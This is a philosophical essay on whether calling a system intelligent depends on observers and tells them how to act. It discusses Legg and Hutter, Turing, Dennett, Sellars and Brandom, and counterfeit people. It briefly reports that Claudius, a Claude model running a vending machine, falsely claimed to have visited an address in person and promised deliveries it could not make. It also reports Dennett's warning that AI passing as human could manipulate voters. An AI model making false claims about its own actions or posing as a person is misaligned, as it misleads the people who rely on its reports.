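K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Suppose a specialist gets the full reward of 1 in one 20-bit environment and nothing elsewhere, while a generalist gets half the reward in each of three 10-bit environments. The generalist's total is 1,536 times as high. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

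The formula doesn't include anyone's opinion of the machine, so a machine could score highly even if nobody had ever met it, or if everyone who met it thought it was broken. The score also doesn't depend on how the machine works inside, so two agents that would always act alike get the same score. Block would object to this as much as he objects to behaviourism.

Nobody can compute K exactly, so a practical test can only estimate the score from a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter defend this by comparing intelligence with randomness. Statisticians test whether a series of numbers is random by looking for many kinds of pattern, but a series could pass every test and still have a hidden pattern. If "random" just meant "passes our tests", that series would be random. Legg and Hutter conclude that we should define intelligence as well as we can and then look for better tests. Anyone who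 accepts this will think that Proudfoot's formula confuses a test with the thing it tests for. She can reply that this distinction applies to randomness but not to beauty or humour, and that the dispute is about which of them intelligence resembles.

Human judgement also affects the capacity view in two places. The first is the choice of computer, which affects the length of the shortest program and can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant solution. The second place is the choice of definition. They say the formula must describe something that people can reasonably call intelligence, and they wonder whether human beings would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since our brains are rather specialised. If people scored below a program that keeps a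 simple table, most of us would conclude that the formula measured something else. So the formula can't overturn too many of our ordinary judgements and still be about intelligence. This doesn't make intelligence depend on our responses, because people also had to decide what "temperature" would mean before they could measure it.

### Whether every observer can be wrong

| Account | Whose response counts | Can every observer be wrong? |
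|---|---|---|
| Turing, as Proudfoot reads him | Average interrogators in the game | Not about a machine that passes, but possibly about one that fails |
| Legg and Hutter | Nobody's | Yes, since the score does not depend on what anyone thinks |
| Dennett | Nobody's in particular, but predictions must succeed for those who make them | Yes, since a pattern may exist that nobody has noticed |
| Sellars and Brandom | That of people who give reasons and ask for them | Yes, since someone can challenge any verdict, though not all of them at once |

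The judgment of average interrogators is different from public opinion. Shlomo Danziger interprets Turing as holding that a machine is intelligent if society sees it as potentially intelligent. Proudfoot answers that Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, and that he often made fun of popular opinion about machines. On her reading, if a machine would pass the game, the whole population could deny that any machine thinks and be wrong. Similarly, a ripe tomato in a dark cupboard is red because it would look red to anyone who took it out.

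Dennett's observer is harder to fool than Turing's interrogator in one respect. The interrogator gives her verdict at the end of a conversation, and on the first version of response-dependence, nothing that happens later can show that she and all the others were wrong. Dennett's observer keeps making predictions, and if they start to fail, she was wrong to rely on the intentional stance, however convincing the machine seemed. But Dennett rejects the idea that a machine could lack beliefs even if she and everyone else could always predict it, in every kind of situation, by ascribing those beliefs to it, so he too ties belief to what observers can do.

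In Brandom's account, the thing that people are judging must also be able to judge them. In Turing's test, the interrogator decides whether a machine is the human contestant, but the machine needs no opinion about her and can pass without catching her in a mistake. A partner in reasoning might tell her that her question makes no sense, and she might have to agree.

Suppose a machine designs bridges that look absurd to every engineer but all stay up, and it talks so strangely that it always fails the imitation game. Proudfoot's formula doesn't settle whether the machine is intelligent, because failing the game proves nothing. Legg and Hutter would call it intelligent if it did as well at enough other tasks. Dennett could say that the engineers had missed a pattern, since anyone who assumed that the machine wanted its bridges to stand would have correctly predicted that they would. A follower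 of Brandom would want to ask the machine why one of the piers is so thin and see whether an engineer could check its answer.

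## Whether calling a system intelligent tells observers what to do

An engineer who asks the bridge-designing machine why one of its piers is so thin must think its answer could be worth hearing. A colleague who takes the machine for a lucky generator of odd shapes won't bother to ask. It looks as if they act differently because she calls the machine intelligent and he doesn't. If so, "intelligent" is action-guiding, and the accounts of Dennett and Sellars suggest an argument for this:

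1. To call a system intelligent is to treat it as thinking.
2. To treat a system as thinking is to predict it by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, or to hold it answerable for what it claims.
3. Anyone who does either of these has reasons to act in some ways and not in others.
4. So anyone who calls a system intelligent has such reasons.

### Gaps in the argument

The first step is false as it stands. A shop may call a kettle intelligent even though nobody there treats it as thinking, and the station clerk can forecast the travel program's advice without calling the program intelligent. People also use the word to rank thinkers. A teacher who says a pupil is not very intelligent still asks him how he got his answer.

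The step is more plausible as a claim about a speaker's commitments. Someone who sincerely calls the travel program intelligent is committed to saying that treating it as thinking would be appropriate, even if she never uses it herself.

The "or" in the second step causes a different problem. A reviewer might call the program intelligent because she can predict its advice from what it "wants", and a reader might conclude that its reasons are worth hearing. But the clerk could predict a program well even if all its reasons were bad. Anyone drawing a conclusion about how to act therefore has to specify which kind of treatment it concerns.

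The main objection is to the third step. A chess player has a reason to move her bishop diagonally, but knowing how bishops move gives a passer-by no reason to play. Similarly, Dennett and Sellars may have described exactly what it is to treat something as thinking without saying when anyone ought to do so. The word "appropriate" in the revised first step only obscures this gap. Closing it requires a standard for when the treatment is appropriate, and the two accounts suggest different ones.

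### Using the stance when it pays

Dennett wrote in 1971 that the decision to take the intentional stance is "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". He expected the stance to be useful when we have reason to think that a system is well designed and doubt that we could practically predict its behavior from its design or its physics. The clerk meets both conditions, but an engineer with the program's code and plenty of time may not meet the second.

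This rule covers many things, including trees. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood*, reports that loggers in the Maine woods say a young spruce "wants" to spread its limbs and that pines don't like to get their feet wet. A small fire lit under an apple tree in late autumn can "trick" it into thinking that spring has come, and it will blossom. Dennett considers this way of talking an efficient way to predict and control trees for people who don't know the mechanisms. The loggers still cut the spruce down, and saying what it wants gives them no reason not to.

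*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", under which we may ascribe thoughts and wants only when they unite episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A dog that wants her owner's chair might scratch at the door one day and fetch her lead the next, both to make the owner get up, and the desire for the chair connects the two. A thermostat turns off a boiler for the same reason every time, so there are no differing episodes to connect. This is better guidance than Dennett's because an observer can use it to decide when to refrain from the stance as well as when to adopt it.

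Both rules are about explaining and predicting, but people sometimes take the stance for another reason. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, gives the example of asking what a comatose patient would wish. Her family may not expect her to do anything again, so they have no behaviour to predict. They ask because they already regard her as a person whose wishes count. An obligation gives them a reason to take the stance, even though a rule that recommends it only when it helps them predict would advise against it.

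### Whether to board the 9.10

Suppose that the clerk and the traveller agree that the travel program is intelligent. The program's reason for taking the 9.10 is that the 9.40 misses the connection, and the traveller still has to decide whether to rely on that reason and board the 9.10. He can check it against the printed timetable in 10 minutes, and we can assume that the check would reveal any mistake in time. If he doesn't check and the reason is wrong, he loses 60 minutes.

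Let p be the chance that the reason is right. Without a check, he loses 60 × (1 − p) minutes on average, and with one he always loses 10. So he should rely on the program only if

60 × (1 − p) < 10, which means p > 5/6.

If a wrong reason would instead make him miss a ferry and lose 600 minutes, he should rely on the reason only if p is greater than 59/60.

Suppose the program's reasons are right nine times out of ten. If the traveller relies on one without checking it, he loses an average of 6 minutes in the first case and 60 minutes in the second, so he should board without checking in the first case and check in the second. The program is equally intelligent in both cases, so he can't decide whether to check just from knowing that it is intelligent.

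The label might still affect the traveller's estimate of p, but it is a poor guide. A departure board that nobody calls intelligent may be right 99 times out of 100, while an intelligent program may be using last week's timetable. Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes how Anthropic put one of its Claude models, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a real vending machine. Claudius managed the accounts very badly. It also claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Somebody who found Claudius intelligent in conversation would still have been foolish to expect that delivery. The traveller has to estimate the program's reliability separately for each subject, using its record.

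A program that gives good reasons may also be quicker to check. If its answer shows which line of the timetable it used, the traveller might need only 2 minutes to check it. The threshold for the 60-minute loss then rises from 5/6 to 29/30, so he should now check a program that is right nine times out of ten. The better explanation means he should accept fewer answers unchecked, because a 2-minute check is worth making even when a mistake is fairly unlikely. A less reliable check lowers the threshold. If the 10-minute check finds only half of the mistakes, he should skip it whenever p is above 2/3.

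Checking the timetable tests only whether the claim is true. Dennett says that anyone who makes an assertion must be ready to defend it with both evidence that it is true and evidence from her behaviour that she believes it. The traveller can look for evidence of belief by watching what the program tells the next passenger. Dennett adds that such challenges must be the exception, and the traveller can use the calculation to decide when to make one.

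The calculation would be the same if a stranger on the platform had told him about the 9.40. But if his wife had told him and he insisted on checking before boarding, she might reasonably be hurt. Her hurt would be hard to express in minutes, and it would come from how he regards her.

### What recognition brings with it

For Sellars, recognising something as a person involves seeing oneself as having duties towards it. The third step of the argument then has no gap, because nobody can recognise a person and still wonder whether this gives her any reason to act. Dennett accepts something similar about persons, though not about intentional systems in general. He quotes the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that recognising a person requires treating him accordingly, and that this treatment is closely tied to our duties.

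Treating someone as a person does not require kindness. Dennett cites Thomas Nagel's remark that extremely hostile behaviour is compatible with treating someone as a person, and Dwight Van de Vate's observation that a murderer treats his victim as a person, unlike someone who commits certain kinds of manslaughter. Recognising someone as a person therefore affects what people have reason to do, but it does not make them friendly.

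Sellars's answer leaves a gap at an earlier point because it doesn't tell us whom to recognise. If duties came only with recognition, a landlord could escape his duties to his tenants by not recognising them. Dennett considers the possibility that "person" works like "chic", where the chic are just the people whom other self-declared chic people consider chic. If that were all there is to being a person, he remarks, we might have to reconsider how much importance we give it. Brandom faces a similar circle, because on his view people become reasoners by treating one another as reasoners.

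A follower of Sellars can point out that, whatever the landlord's attitude, the tenants can answer his questions, find mistakes in his accounts and withdraw a complaint when he shows it is unfounded. She can then say that we ought to recognise whatever can do these things. This principle is sensible, but it goes beyond an account of what recognition is, so it needs its own defence. It is fairly easy to defend taking the tenants' claims seriously, because anyone who wants to know whether the rent is correct has a reason to listen to whoever can show that it isn't. It is harder to explain why being able to check the accounts should give the tenants a right to a warm house.

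### Counterfeit people

Observers can give recognition to the wrong things. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, Dennett warned against "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human beings online. He compared them to forged money, which destroys the trust that trade depends on. He feared that they would talk voters into policies that left voters open to more manipulation, or would make people stop paying attention altogether. He wanted the law to ban making counterfeit people and passing them on, and to hold companies liable for misuse of their products. He also proposed a watermark, like the pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes, so that phones and computers could warn users of a fake.

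Some readers thought Dennett had no right to complain about counterfeit people. If usefulness justifies the intentional stance, a lonely man can reply that he finds it useful to treat a chatbot as a real friend. Others answered, rightly it seems, that Dennett never equated persons with intentional systems. A chatbot could have real beliefs, in Dennett's sense, and still be a counterfeit person, just as a forged banknote is still a real piece of paper. Another reader pointed out that counterfeit people are dangerous because somebody benefits when we treat them as real. A company may profit when a customer mistakes its chatbot for a friend, although the customer loses by it. So a rule to use the stance when it is useful also has to specify who should benefit.

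Dennett's warning raises a further difficulty for his own rule. In 1971 he said one could always refuse to take the stance towards a chess computer. But in a later essay, in a passage Schliesser quotes, he says our inclination to treat anything that seems to talk sensibly as a person is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". He describes this as adopting the intentional stance, which blurs his earlier distinction between an intentional system and a person.

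Shevlin recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and tried to get it legal representation. If even engineers can't help seeing a system this way, there is little point in telling them when to do so. But they can still decide how to act on that impression, such as whether to hire a lawyer or send money.

The people who build these systems have more choice. Papagni and Koeszegi think it is ethical to design machines whose behaviour seems intentional, provided that users know what they are dealing with before the interaction begins. They also think ordinary users have no workable way to understand such machines other than by treating them as intentional. Shevlin suggests that language models should not claim emotions or bodily sensations that they plausibly lack, though it may be acceptable for them to speak of their beliefs.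 The two rules work well together, because a user who read a notice at the start may no longer be thinking about it when the chatbot says, days later, that it missed her.

Schliesser accepts that there is a danger but qualifies Dennett's account of it. People have often treated other people and animals as things, so the tendency to see persons everywhere can't be irresistible. He thinks the trouble comes from companies that design systems to trigger it. He also doubts the comparison with forged money, since forgery mainly harmed rulers who collected taxes in their own coin, and states later stopped executing people for it. His main worry is that fear of deception will lead to too much surveillance and make people trust one another less. For example, a website that required everyone to prove they were human might also shut out a whistleblower who could not safely give her name.

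### Refusing to hear a reason

People can also fail to recognise that someone has reasons to give. Suppose a patient on a psychiatric ward says that his new tablets make him dizzy when he stands up. The nurse takes this as a symptom of his illness. She notes that he complains every morning and correctly predicts that he will complain the next day, so her prediction gives her no sign that she has made a mistake. Dennett observes that when we declare a man insane, we stop treating him as accountable and deny him most rights, but unless he is very ill, we still deal with him almost exactly as we would normally. The nurse may therefore have had plenty of evidence that her patient could give a sensible report.

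Her refusal may cause her to miss a dangerous fall in his blood pressure. It also wrongs him, because he gave her a good reason and she did not consider it. Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than he deserves. The patient would have suffered this wrong even if another nurse had overheard him and changed the tablets.

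Only the first effect clearly carries over to the travel program. If the program sends a message that a bridge on the line has closed, and the clerk deletes it because she thinks machines can't have reasons, she may strand a trainload of passengers, but it is much less clear that she has wronged the program.

One of the two mistakes usually does more harm than the other. The clerk needs only a minute to consider whether the bridge might be closed and can telephone the signal box to find out, but someone who gives their savings or affections to a counterfeit person may take months to recover. People can still choose something between trusting a machine completely and ignoring it.

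### A stance for machines that work with people

Observers might make fewer of these mistakes if they had another stance to choose. In *The AI-Stance* (2023), Strasser and Wilby propose one for machines that act together with people.

Strasser and Wilby begin with what it takes for two people to do something together. Two cooks who make a hollandaise sauce both intend to make it, and their action would not be truly joint if one of them were whisking at gunpoint. Strasser and Wilby think that existing machines can't share an end in this way, because people set a machine's goals when they design it or give it instructions. But a machine may be an expert at finding means to those goals, so they conclude that people who take the design stance credit it with too little intelligence. Taking the intentional stance means crediting it with too much, because people are then led to think of the machine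 as a full moral agent, and it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down in the middle of a task.

Someone who takes the AI-stance treats the machine as fully rational about means but not rational at all about ends. A traveller would decide whether to save time or money, then let the program choose the train. Strasser and Wilby also use the stance to divide responsibility within a limited domain. If a machine acts too fast for its human partner to intervene, for instance, the partner may deserve less of the blame.

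This gives users clearer instructions than Dennett's rule does, but it is doubtful that the instructions require a new stance, because the AI-stance looks like the intentional stance with an added warning. Strasser and Wilby acknowledge that Dennett does not infer moral agency from the intentional stance and recommends a separate "personal stance" towards ethical beings. Dennett's chess player also already treats the computer as rational about how to achieve one fixed end.

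The warning could also mislead people. Anyone who assumed that Claudius was fully rational about means would have left it in charge of the accounts. Or suppose the traveller says he must reach an office by noon, and the program replies that the office is closed on Mondays. If he has already decided that a program's replies have no bearing on his ends, he may ignore this one and make a wasted journey. Strasser and Wilby could say that reaching the office was only a means to something else, such as renewing his passport. But people usually tell a program their plans, not their ultimate aims, so users would often find the distinction hard to apply.

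Strasser and Wilby quote Dennett's remark that Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would "cease to be merely a tool and become a colleague" if it could ever enter fully into the practice of giving and evaluating reasons. The remark suggests a more flexible approach, in which users would find out what a machine can do by giving it a reason against its goal and watching how it responds. Users who assumed from the start that no machine can evaluate ends would never try this.

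### Comparing "intelligent" with "cruel"

Some ethical words both describe and evaluate, and philosophers call the concepts they express "thick". Calling a schoolmaster cruel describes how he treats his pupils, which a witness could confirm or deny, and also gives parents a reason to send their children elsewhere. If "intelligent" expressed a thick concept, the gap in the argument might close, because calling a system intelligent would also give observers a reason to respond to it in a particular way.

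Calling an act intelligent implies that it was done well in some respect, but how observers should respond depends on their aims. An accountant's intelligence is a reason to hire her, while a burglar's is a reason to buy better locks. In this respect, "intelligent" is more like "poisonous" than "cruel". Most people have a reason to leave a poisonous mushroom alone, but a poisoner has a reason to pick it. A schoolmaster's cruelty, by contrast, counts against him even for a parent who likes his examination results.

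"Person" is a better candidate than "intelligent" for a word that tells observers what to do. Dennett quotes John Locke, who called it a "forensic term", one that assigns actions and their merit to agents who are capable of a law. Dennett concludes that this moral notion and the notion of an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent are not separate concepts but two unstable resting points on one continuum. If he is right, somebody who calls the travel program a person can't comfortably add that nobody owes it anything, as she easily could if she had only called it intelligent.

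A follower of Brandom might use "intelligent" more strictly, for things that we ought to ask for reasons. Calling a program intelligent would then imply that observers should ask it for reasons, but they would have to settle whether they should before they could apply the word. People can also reject the evaluation that a thick concept carries. Many people who know which behaviour their grandparents called "unladylike" see no reason to avoid it. So even if "intelligent" were thick, observers could still question whether they should act on the evaluation it carried.

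### What we owe a system that may not feel

If someone feeds the travel program a false timetable for fun, he wrongs the passengers who miss their trains. It is harder to say whether he also wrongs the program, especially if it feels nothing.

The intentional stance doesn't help much here. One reader in the Daily Nous discussion noted that, on Dennett's view, we could use the stance to predict two systems about equally well even if only one were conscious, although the two could not behave identically in every detail. Dennett's conditions for being a person include self-consciousness, but he explains that as reasoning with oneself, which need not involve pain. A program might come close to meeting all of his conditions, and we might still have no idea whether it could suffer.

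Sellars's account has the opposite difficulty with babies and dogs. Nobody can discuss reasons with them, but we owe it to them not to hurt them, and the obvious explanation is that they can feel pain. If feeling can create duties where there is no reasoning, an account based on reasoning leaves out some of our duties. It may still be right about others, such as the duty to consider an objection.

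Shevlin imagines aliens with an advanced industrial civilisation, complex social relationships and art, who might have nothing like our emotions, hunger or pain. He argues that we would still have to ascribe beliefs and desires to them to recognise them as intelligent agents. He uses the aliens to discuss belief, but we can also use them to test what we owe such beings. Suppose they sell us a harbour and we never pay. We have caused them no pain, yet they can show us the contract and ask why we broke it, and it is natural to think that we have wronged them.

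Someone may object that the aliens have lost nothing that matters to them, because nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Dennett can reply that they wanted the money, and Sellars can reply that we had committed ourselves to paying it, but neither reply fully meets the objection. Dennett's account of what it is to want something does not explain why it matters whether a being without feelings gets what it wants. Sellars explains how people commit themselves to one another, but a person can also promise himself that he will learn the piano, and it is not obvious that he wrongs anybody if he gives up.

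Duties concerning the travel program may therefore have different grounds. If it can't feel, nobody has a duty to spare it pain, but the clerk still has good reason to listen when it reports that a bridge is closed, because the passengers need to know. Whether to delete the program is harder to judge. The railway could ask it for reasons against deletion, and might learn that it holds the only copy of Sunday's timetable. To find out whether the program itself has anything to lose, the railway would need a theory of which things can feel or have interests of their own, and neither Dennett's account of prediction nor Sellars's account of reasons provides one.
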